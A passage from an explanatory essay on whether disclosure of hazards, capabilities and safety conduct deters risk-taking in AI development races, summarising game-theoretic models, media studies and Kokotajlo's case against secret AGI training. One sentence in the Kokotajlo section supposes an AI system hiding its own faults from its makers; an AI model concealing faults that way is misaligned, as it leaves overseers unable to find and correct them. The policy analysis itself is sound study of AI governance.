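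The racers can fairly reply that restraint also imposes a risk. Nobody has asked Brazilians or Kenyans whether they would accept a greater chance of living under Chinese dominance. If every affected person had to consent, governments may neither race nor hold back, yet they have to do one or the other. It is more realistic to demand that people who answer to the public make the decision, and that the public know what the choice is.

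The Future of Life Institute proposes something like this in its statement, which would keep the ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The result suggests the American public has not accepted the risk, but it does not show what people would say if they expected China to go ahead regardless.

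People can be told about a risk without consenting to it. A patient who hears the risks of an operation can refuse it, and a family that learns the chemical plant next door might explode can at least move, but nobody can move away from a global disaster. Still, people who know about a danger can vote, protest or go to court, and a government cannot claim that voters accepted a danger it hid from them.

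Katzke and Futerman expect that a country racing to build superintelligence would work quickly, in secret and without public input, which they think would weaken its claim to be defending democracy. A developer may have to keep some of its methods secret if rivals are trying to steal the technology, but it can still tell the public how likely it thinks a disaster is.

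## The view that public disclosure would deter risk-taking

Disclosing a danger to the public may also reduce it, because a developer that expects outsiders to learn which precautions it skipped might skip fewer. The pressure could come from customers, courts, insurers, regulators, rivals or the developer's own employees. These groups care about different things, and some can act only after the harm has occurred.

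### Who could make carelessness expensive

Customers can react within days. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, recall that in May 2024 a new AI feature in Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Google adjusted the feature after the answer spread through social media and then the press. After The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings made by Siri, Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in. In both cases the people at risk were users. Customers have less reason to leave when a product endangers strangers, such as the hospital in the earlier example.

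Courts can protect strangers too. The hospital could sue the developer whose model helped its attacker, and a published record of skipped tests would make negligence easier to prove. Earlier work has considered how this threat shapes what companies build. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) cites a model by Viscusi and Moore of a firm that decides on safety and innovation while facing product liability. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a developer can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

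An insurer that can see which precautions a developer takes can charge a careless one more, or refuse to cover it, before anything goes wrong. This works only for harms the insurer could afford to pay for, because a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer adds little to the premium.

Regulators can hold back a release without waiting for a victim to complain. To do so, they need the information in time, staff who understand it, and the legal power to act on it.

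Employees often know about a skipped test long before outsiders do. They can object, resign or talk to a journalist, and a developer that depends on a small number of skilled researchers has reason to worry about all three. Companies sometimes try to keep employees from speaking out. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a Vox investigation which found that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the press attention, which made later disclosures easier.

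A developer that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know whether they have, and public disclosure can provide that information. Disclosure can help in this way even though rivals have no interest in punishing carelessness for its own sake.

### A race in which carelessness can come to light

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers risk being found out. The first of two developers to complete a number of rounds of work wins a large prize, *B*. In each round, they also share a smaller benefit, *b*, in proportion to their speeds, such as the revenue from their current products.

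Working safely reduces a developer's payoff by *c* in each round. Working unsafely avoids this loss and raises the developer's speed from 1 to *s*, but in each round there is a probability *p* that the unsafe work is discovered. If it is, nobody uses the developer's product, and the developer gets no benefit for that round. Unsafe work may also lead to a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned.

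Leave aside the prize and the setbacks for a moment. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns *b*/2 − *c* in a round, and an unsafe one earns (1 − *p*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) on average. Safe work therefore pays when

*p* > 1 − (*s* + 1)(*b* − 2*c*)/(2*sb*).

In most of their examples, Han and colleagues set *b* at 4, *c* at 1 and *s* at 1.5. With these values, working safely is the better choice against a safe rival only if the chance of exposure is above 58%. Against an unsafe rival the threshold is 43%, because a safe developer gets the whole benefit in any round when the rival is exposed. If the chance of exposure is between 43% and 58%, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one would work safely and the other would not.

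Han and colleagues bring back the prize and the setbacks in a simulation of developers who copy whichever way of working has earned more. In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to a developer's earnings per round. Without exposure, developers who always work safely tend to displace unsafe ones only if the chance of a setback is above 64%. With a 50% chance of exposure in each round, they do so even if setbacks never happen.

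Exposure hardly matters in a short race. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one earns the equivalent of 150 a round from the prize and at most 2.4 from its current products. Even if it were exposed in every round, it would lose less than 2% of its earnings. Safe work then spreads only if the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, although developers as a group would do better by working safely once the chance exceeded 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. With five developers instead of two, the 78% threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

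Making the punishment last longer does not help if the developer can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an exposed developer loses its benefit in later rounds, and the result for short races did not change. The result would be different if a single exposure forfeited the prize. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish, so a 2% chance of exposure in each round would leave it about a one-in-four chance of finishing uncaught. Safe work would then be the better choice against a safe rival, even with no setbacks. A boycott of a few months may therefore do little to deter a company that expects to reach superintelligence within a few years, but the prospect of losing its licence to operate could be a strong deterrent.

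Han and colleagues also warn against too much monitoring, finding that less of it would raise social welfare in long races with a low risk of setbacks. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to bystanders. When they let a setback hurt the rival as well, unsafe work becomes more common in long races, because careful developers no longer escape the damage. If much of the damage falls on people outside the race, the case for monitoring is stronger than their figures suggest.

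Real competitors also differ in how many others they compete with and influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race on networks. Little changed on an even grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbours, but unsafe work became rarer in almost every case when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The researchers suggest that well-designed measures aimed at an influential minority could change how everyone behaves. If so, disclosure rules might have much of their effect even if they covered only the companies that others imitate.

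### What it takes to deter a developer just behind

All the developers in Han and colleagues' race start level, but the developer with most to gain from cutting corners may be the one just behind the leader. The earlier arithmetic for laggards can include exposure too. A developer wins with probability *p*₀ if it is careful and *p*₁ if it is careless, its enmity is *e*, and a careless win leads to disaster with probability *d*. Suppose that exposure has a probability *q* and costs the developer *L*, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. Cutting corners then pays only if

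*p*₁(*e* − *d*) − *ep*₀ > *qL*.

The left-hand side is the temptation, or what the developer would gain from carelessness if nobody ever found out. The right-hand side is the penalty it should expect. With enmity of 0.8, a 10% chance of disaster and the same invented chances of winning as before, the results are:

| Position | Chance of winning, careful and careless | Temptation | Loss that deters it if exposure is 50% likely | Chance of exposure that deters it if exposure costs it the race |
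|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50%, 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Just behind | 10%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 71% |
| Far behind | 1%, 2% | 0.006 | 0.012 | 43% |

A small fine or a few lost contracts would deter a developer that is level with its rival, but only an expected loss ten times as large would deter one that is just behind. Disclosure therefore has the least effect on the developer most tempted to take risks.

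The last column shows what happens if a careless developer that is exposed loses the race to its rival, for example because a regulator blocks its system. This is a severe punishment for a developer with an even chance of winning. It is much milder for one that would probably lose anyway, so exposure has to be very likely to deter that developer.

Exposure is also a weaker deterrent for a company with less money at stake. A large company with millions of customers can lose a great deal through exposure, but a young company that has few customers and has spent its investors' money cannot. Its owners might reasonably expect a fine to fall on the next owner or the creditors. If the developer just behind had only 0.25 to lose, exposure would have to be at least 80% likely to deter it. If it had less than 0.20 to lose, even certain exposure would not be enough.

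These figures depend on how much carelessness improves the laggard's chance of winning. If it raised that chance only from 10% to 12%, the temptation would fall to 0.004 and almost any penalty would outweigh it. Disclosure is therefore more likely to deter developers from skipping precautions that take little time than from skipping those that might decide the race.

To deter a developer from taking the largest risks, disclosure also has to come before the harm. If a disaster destroys the developer along with everyone else, a later investigation can't punish it further. If the system works and gives the developer a decisive lead, the developer may be too powerful for a court to punish. For these risks, *q* is therefore the chance that the truth comes out before the developer deploys its system. Reports on past incidents can still help if the incidents were small, because customers and regulators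 can act on them before the next system arrives.

### Whether anyone acts on the news

The discussion so far has assumed that someone always reacts when carelessness comes to light. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model what happens when reliable news costs money and people may not bother to pay for it. Companies sell AI products and can make them safe at an extra cost. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose more than that from adopting an unsafe one. They can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free outlet that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for an outlet that investigates and is usually right.

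Only the users who follow the investigative outlet give companies a reason to be safe, because other users treat safe and unsafe products alike. Suppose the outlet is right 90% of the time and a sale is worth 0.4 to a company. If safety costs 0.1, the model's payoffs imply that safety is profitable once 31% of users follow the outlet. If safety costs 0.2, the required share rises to 63%.

In many of the simulations, the press kept products fairly safe without government help, but the improvement did not last. When most products were safe, users stopped paying for information and trusted every product. Some companies then cut corners on safety, users went back to the investigative outlet, and the cycle repeated.

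The press can also fail completely. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of companies and users. In 38.6% of them, the market ended with every company making unsafe products and every user refusing to adopt them. In one comparison, the market settled into the cycle when half the companies began by making safe products, but collapsed when only 45% did. When companies and users occasionally tried something new at random, they could recover even from a complete collapse.

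Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model a case that is favourable to disclosure, because unsafe products harm only the people who choose to use them. They acknowledge that the model does not cover harm to society as a whole.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds regulators and gives the press interests of its own. An outlet can pay to investigate, or save the money and guess. In the model, an outlet with attentive readers gains from investigating only if the cost is less than the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the damage a wrong verdict would do to its reputation. An outlet that nobody listens to gains nothing from investigating. Checking whether an AI company ran its safety tests is expensive, and readers may not learn for years whether a newspaper got it right, so outlets may have little incentive to do this work well.

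The effect of disclosure also depends on whom the press investigates. If the press exposes an unsafe developer, users stay away and the developer earns nothing. If it instead reports that the regulator is doing its job, users adopt the product even when it is unsafe, and the regulator fines the developer. The developer then has a reason to be safe only if the fine is larger than the cost of the precautions. News about the developer can therefore prevent harm that news about the regulator would not, at least where the users are the ones at risk.

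### Letting rivals see each other slow down

Even if customers and regulators did nothing, disclosure could deter risk-taking through the responses of rival developers. Han and colleagues include developers who work safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. In the long race, with no penalty for exposure, these developers tend to displace unsafe ones once the chance of a setback passes 25%. Developers who always work safely tend to do so only above 64%. The copiers' threat to stop working safely protects them, but they can make it only if they can see how carefully their rivals are working.

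A similar threat sustains pacing in the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firms see each other's progress immediately. In another version, a firm builds a system internally and deploys it after a fixed lag, and its rival learns about the system only when it is deployed.

A firm that secretly returns to full speed can use this lag to get ahead. If a firm taking safety precautions moves at a fraction *g* of full speed and the lag is *T* years, the firm that defects gains a lead of *T*(1 − *g*) years of full-speed work before its rival notices, so a longer lag allows a larger lead. With *g* at 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of work at full speed. The rival can then punish the firm by racing too, but since both now move at the same speed, the rival will not catch up.

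The effect of the lag depends on the hazard. If the hazard is too low for pacing to be worth more than racing, openness will not make the firms pace. If it is high enough to rule out racing in the basic version, they can pace however long the lag is. Between those levels, they can keep pacing only if the lag does not exceed a certain maximum.

With the figures from the earlier pacing example and a hazard of 0.15 a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the level where pacing becomes worthwhile, the maximum is only about four months. Firms that barely prefer pacing therefore need to see each other's work with little delay.

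Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that follows a company's research from within. This kind of disclosure, which reveals capabilities, increased the danger in many of the races modelled by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in those races chose their precautions only once, so they could not reward each other's restraint or punish a lack of it.

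If firms can cheat while keeping their capability at the agreed level, restraint also requires their conduct to be visible. A company might cut the staff who test its systems, for example, and a chart of capability would not show this. This problem does not arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm chooses only its speed, and safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

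### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

In this version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a system becomes dangerous only after its developer deploys it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, is more worried about systems that developers keep in-house. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is announced publicly. He expects this delay to grow as companies approach AGI, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop. Meanwhile, the companies could use the system to automate their own research and build much more powerful ones.

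Kokotajlo has two main objections to developing AI in secret. The first is that only a few dozen people would check whether the systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some faults might lead a system to hide them from its makers, and he thinks a single such fault could be catastrophic once the system was more capable than people and had wide access. The second is that the same small group could use the technology to seize power, even if it worked as intended.

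Secrecy also makes exposure by employees less likely, because fewer of them know about a skipped precaution. None of the formal models above includes employees, but a simple calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance of revealing the omission, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them will reveal it is 64% if 50 people know, but 22% if only 12 do. With a possible loss of 0.40, the developer just behind its rival would be careful in the first case and careless in the second.

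Speaking out may also achieve less than employees hope. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the president early and present the project as something America must keep out of Chinese hands. The people with the power to stop the project would then already support it by the time an employee raised the alarm. The president might first think the employee was a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the story.

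Kokotajlo proposes that the heads of AI companies promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and that company commitments and government rules make the promise hard to break. After its systems reached certain scores on agreed tests, a company would have to:

- publish its best internal results on every capability of interest
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, so that they could look for faults and work on alignment
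- publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date
- let its employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission

The first measure is capability disclosure. The safety case would combine hazard and conduct disclosure, and giving researchers access would let outsiders check some of its claims. That makes the proposal stronger than a rule that only requires companies to publish reports, since a careless company could write a reassuring report. The proposal could also reveal faults before they cause harm. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into examining the systems and their safety cases. He does not want companies to publish the models' weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy, because terrorists could use them.

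Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view. He thought openness would intensify the race, and that someone who neglected safety or used AI to seize power would win it. He also thought the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to reach AGI first. He now expects events to be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power.

He also used to expect news of an AGI milestone to make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will already be racing about as hard as they can. He thinks the Chinese government would find out despite any secrecy. The Manhattan Project was kept secret, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did because of Soviet spies. Publishing a safety case would do little to help China go faster, but the American public would learn a good deal from it.

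This reasoning is most persuasive if competitors are already racing at full speed. A competitor that has slowed down or not yet joined can still respond to a rival's published results by speeding up or joining. The comparison with Soviet spies also hardly applies to American companies, which probably learn less about each other by spying. Kokotajlo accepts that his measures would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks companies and officials tend to exaggerate this drawback. He says he is not confident in his conclusions and even less confident in the particular measures.

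The proposal leaves the important decisions with the same small group of people. Many more people would see those decisions, but publishing a safety case does not oblige a company to stop if its critics are right. Kokotajlo's later plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, goes further. According to Lawfare, it recommends a policy path to delaying superintelligence.

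## The view that disclosure fails or speeds up the race

Kokotajlo once feared that openness would make AI developers race harder, and many people still fear this. According to Grey and Segerie, when one company announces a breakthrough, its rivals rush out their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. That worry is mostly about capability disclosure. Critics of hazard and conduct disclosure worry instead that it will achieve nothing, because developers may leave out the bad news and a competitor that already knows the danger may race anyway.

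### When luck helps decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nobody's capability, but they assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give the weaker side a chance. Two states face the same choice as Armstrong and colleagues' teams, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its level of safety *s*. The first state wins with probability

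exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody is sure how to build a technology, and to rise as the method becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they then spent far more on speed and gave safety less weight.

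Suppose both states know they are level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Each state balances that gain against the added danger, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race, and chooses a safety of *s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is again enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, *s* is 0.74 if *m* is 3, but only 0.22 if *m* is 10.

Solving the model for unequal states with the same enmity gives these chances of disaster when both know the gap:

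| Leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |

News of a rival's position can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. The risk is small if two states discover a wide gap between them and large if they discover they are close. The leader becomes more cautious when it learns it is ahead. When *m* is 10, its safety rises from 0.22 in a level race to 0.99 with an advantage of 1. The laggard stays about as reckless as before, but it wins only one race in ten.

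Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the gaps that might exist and compare the result with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. Public knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability µ of 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer when *m* rises above about 6. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the same risk for those values, about 49%, whether knowledge is private or public, so the difference in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example comes entirely from luck. An *m* of 6 is also a high threshold, since a state that dropped every precaution would then beat an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8% of the time.

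The case for openness is stronger when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because luck changes behaviour most in close races. If the better performer might lose anyway, states that know the race is close gain much less from each cut in safety, so they restore their precautions more quickly than states that cannot see each other's progress.

Part of the older result still holds. States that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own. But AI companies do know something about their own systems, so the practical choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public, and the older warning against disclosure holds only for very decisive races.

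Both effects have historical examples, though a handful of cases is too few to test the model. President Eisenhower let the American satellite programme proceed slowly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then hurried and had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race.

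The model also predicts that states will choose less safety if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, each chooses up to 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's safety counted.

For AI, the effect of disclosure depends largely on how decisive the race is and how decisive people think it is. The commercial lead has changed quickly so far, which suggests that *m* is low and that companies could safely reveal their positions. An intelligence explosion might raise *m*, and openness could then become dangerous late in the race. Exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could make openness dangerous earlier, because a government that believes them will act as if *m* were high. In a plain-language summary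 of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to put too much weight on any one model, including their own.

### Showing rivals the way

In that model, a state learns how capable its rival is but not how the rival achieved it. Real publications often reveal some of both. Readers of Kokotajlo's post for the AI Futures Project disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that his measures would point rivals towards the right research, help them raise very large investments and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs.

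Another reader replied that these were good reasons for a company not to publish alone, but that a rule for every company should be judged by whether American companies would really spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. If they wouldn't, helping the rivals catch up would do little to reduce safety, and publication might get people outside the industry involved. The reader also suspected that investors and insiders already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype.

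The reply is persuasive about news insiders already have, but much less so about methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A company can avoid helping rivals this way by publishing what its system can do and keeping the method secret. Rivals can still learn from a result that an approach is worth trying, as they did from OpenAI's o1.

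If results are hidden, a leader can't rule out that its rivals are level with it, so it may not dare to use its lead to take precautions. It could send spies to find out, but if both sides' spies also steal methods, the lead shrinks, and discovering an unexpected spy may increase enmity. Published results avoid both problems if rivals believe them. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", which he later acknowledged was a bluff. Figures from an outside evaluator would therefore be more useful to everyone than a company's or a government's own boasts.

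*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a 2026 essay, proposes that any company using a new model internally should have to offer the same model to researchers at other companies. Suppose that Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for scientific research. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to overtake DeepMind in science. Under the rule, DeepMind could use that model too, and combine it with data that Anthropic lacks. Companies would then have less reason to hurry towards AI that automates AI research, because their rivals would share the benefit. Companies already know how valuable such tools are. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

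The proposal resembles the full sharing of research that Gan found would slow every laboratory down, except that companies would share only finished models. Its acknowledged drawbacks are that lagging companies would speed up at first, and that Chinese laboratories could continue unrestrained if the rule covered only American ones. A company might also cheat by offering rivals a weakened version or charging an absurd price. A good coding model earns a lot of money from ordinary customers, so the rule would remove only one of the reasons to build it.

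### Good news first

Disclosure cannot deter carelessness if developers omit it from what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they publish about their models. The average score for information about risks was 32%, lower than for capabilities. The index attributes this gap to incentives, since capability results help sell a model while a published risk may help an injured customer sue. Companies also tend to describe their safeguards in general terms without publishing evidence that they work.

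Competition may also reduce disclosure. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. If so, disclosure would be weakest during a race, when the public most needs it.

Supporters of disclosure reply that selective publishing is an argument for common rules. A law could specify which tests a company must report and in what form, so that it couldn't report only the flattering ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the danger of "transparency washing", in which a company appears open but reveals little of use. It recommends clear standards and public disclosure, so that journalists, academics and campaigners can check what companies say. It also argues that well-designed rules need not do much damage to trade secrets or security. Rules can't eliminate selective disclosure,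 because a company will still know more than it is required to report.

Disclosure can also make a more careful company look worse than a less careful one. Suppose one company tests its model and reports that the model gave dangerous help in 3% of attempts, while another runs no test and reports nothing. A journalist can write about the first company's result but has nothing to write about the second. A cautious buyer might be suspicious of the second company's silence, but few buyers know which tests a company should have run.

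*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that developers that describe how they use and safeguard their internal models can earn more trust than those that provide no information. This is plausible for regulators and business customers, who may understand what an empty report means. For the general public, the remedy is to have one outside body run the same test on both companies, so that people can compare the 3% with the competitor's figure.

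Punishing bad results may also discourage companies from looking for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault. If the company tests for the fault and finds it, it must report it and will lose 10. If the company doesn't test, a fault comes to light in only a quarter of cases, but the company then loses 20. The expected loss is 2 with testing and 1 without, so the company would rather not test, even if the test were free.

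*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the same concern. Participants thought developers might have strong reasons to suppress information without some protection for reporting it. They suggested a safe harbour, a rule that limits a company's liability for what it discloses. In the example, a safe harbour that reduced the loss from a reported fault to 3 would lower the expected loss from testing to 0.6, and the company would test if the test itself cost less than 0.4. The protection should cover prompt reporting but not the decision to release a model with a known fault, since protecting that decision would remove the penalty meant to make the company careful.

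A detailed report can itself be an information hazard, so the workshop's participants favoured disclosing general findings to the public and detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies.

Finally, the public may take a warning for an advertisement, because a company that calls its own model frighteningly powerful is also telling investors that the model is powerful. People have less reason for this suspicion when the company backs the warning with a sacrifice, such as delaying a release, or when the warning comes from someone with nothing to sell. People are also unlikely to suspect marketing when a company admits a failure that doesn't make its technology look impressive, such as skipping a test.

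### A disaster that cancels out

These objections all concern whether the truth gets out and whether people believe it. A more radical objection is that competitors would race even if everyone knew exactly how dangerous the race was. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), the source of the "suicide region" described earlier, describes a model of this kind in terms borrowed from finance. In its model, two competitors each hold an option to deploy artificial general intelligence and must decide when to use it.

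Let *V* be the value of the technology, π the probability that it works safely, *D* the loss that each competitor suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the cost of deploying. The competitor that deploys second keeps a share *S* of the value. The two positions are then worth:

- leading: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- following: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor subtracts one from the other. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

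In an invented example, the technology is worth 8, deploying it costs 1, the winner takes everything, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each competitor loses 50. Leading is worth −4.6 and following −10, so each competitor would rather lead, even though it expects a loss from leading. If each competitor would lose 100 in the catastrophe instead, leading is worth −14.6 and following −20. Both positions are much worse, but the advantage of leading is still 5.4.

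The example therefore falls in the suicide region, which runs from *V* = 1.25 to 13.75 when the catastrophe causes a loss of 50, and to 26.25 when the loss is 100.

Tan expects a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to achieve little unless it leads governments to change the rewards and penalties. The disaster would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out. Many people hope instead that such a disaster would frighten competitors into caution, as the Chernobyl accident changed attitudes to nuclear power.

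A warning could make matters worse if each competitor thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a competitor thinks its own system has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's has a 70% chance. By its own estimates, leading reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That reduction adds 5 to the advantage of leading if the harm from a catastrophe is valued at 50, and 10 if it is valued at 100. Tan calls this addition a "saviour premium", which formalizes the claim that responsible developers must win to keep out careless ones.

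A penalty that falls only on the competitor that deploys does not cancel out. In the original example, if that competitor also had to pay more than 27 after a catastrophe, it would no longer want to lead. In the first version of Tan's paper, the liability needed to close the suicide region falls to zero when the winner takes everything. This cannot be right, because the pressure to race is greatest then. A later version replaces that liability with 2*D*, the combined loss of both competitors, which is 100 in the example. This figure omits the public's losses, which would raise it further.

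No company could pay that much after a catastrophe, so the later version suggests requiring developers to deposit money before deployment, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would be far smaller than 2*D*, but could still make some reckless deployments unprofitable.

### What makes the disaster cancel

The cancellation depends on what a competitor expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the follower waits while its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting protects nobody. Waiting could protect people if the rival might wait too.

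Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys anyway, and suppose that if both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If the winner takes everything, waiting is worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and the advantage of deploying becomes

π*V* − *I* − (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster has no effect on a competitor's decision only if *q* is 1, meaning the competitor is certain its rival will deploy. In the example, a competitor facing a loss of 50 deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to do so. If the loss is 100, the threshold rises to 73%. A competitor that thought its rival 60% likely to deploy would therefore hold back if it learned that the loss was 100 rather than 50, but one that was certain its rival would deploy would go ahead in either case.

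*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that can respond to each other. Each keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. The danger lasts until both have stopped, and they then keep earning profits from what they have built. Both firms always end up stopping if each can immediately see when the other stops, each knows the other is rational, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gains from going further. Each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will soon want to stop too.

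If a firm takes too long to discover that its rival has stopped, this restraint can break down and both may race until disaster strikes. But faster news is not always better when each firm suspects that the other may never stop. It reduces the disadvantage of stopping first, because the rival will soon find out and can follow, but it also reduces the disadvantage of waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible to sustain, and a larger one can make it possible again.

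At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He said, "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. If they meant it, they believe their rivals could slow down, and the possibility of catastrophe still affects their decisions.

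Two other assumptions make Tan's result stronger than it might be in practice. One is that the follower gets nothing. In the example, a follower that kept more than about 42% of the value would rather follow than lead, and AI companies have so far shared the market. The other is that waiting does not make a system safer. Tan assumes that more research time does, but compares leading and following at the same moment, which leaves out the extra time a competitor could gain by waiting.

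### Danger in general and danger by comparison

Tan's argument applies to one kind of hazard disclosure, the announcement that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Disclosing how safe one developer's system is compared with another's can have a different effect. Suppose the competitor in the example learns that its rival's system is 90% likely to work safely, against 80% for its own. With a loss of 50, the advantage of leading falls from 5.4 to 0.4. With a loss of 100, it becomes −4.6, and the competitor would rather let its rival win. In this case, a larger catastrophe encourages restraint even though the rival is certain to deploy.

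Few companies would believe a rival's claim to be safer, and a government that feared its rival's victory might not care which side was safer. But proof of the rival's precautions could at least remove the saviour premium, and conduct disclosure is the kind of disclosure most likely to provide it. Publishing which tests a developer ran does not show competitors how to build a more capable model, so the argument about leakage is much weaker here than against publishing research results. Some security details still need to stay private because attackers could use them.

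Capability disclosure is harder to judge because its effect depends on what it reveals. Tan expects that a leader can slow down if it learns its rival is far behind, but that a company will rush desperately if it learns a rival is about to deploy. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings on wide and narrow gaps. A regulator that received regular figures from every company would not know in advance which kind of news they would contain.

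The main objections to conduct disclosure are that developers will avoid it or that nobody will act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that transparency alone neither repairs harm nor guarantees that anyone is held accountable for it. But penalties also require information. For example, a regulator could not decide whether to return a developer's deposit without knowing whether the developer had earned its safety certificate.

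## Do those who are behind take more risk? The evidence

A regulator with limited staff would want to know which developers to watch most closely. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous competitor can be a laggard close enough to win by cutting corners, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a laggard adds no danger until it catches up. It is hard to tell from the AI race itself which model is closer to the truth, because the race has few competitors and nobody can rerun it with them in a different order. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, sport and finance, where researchers can compare many people in different positions.

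### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the argument into a game. They matched people online in pairs and asked each to play a company racing a rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps.

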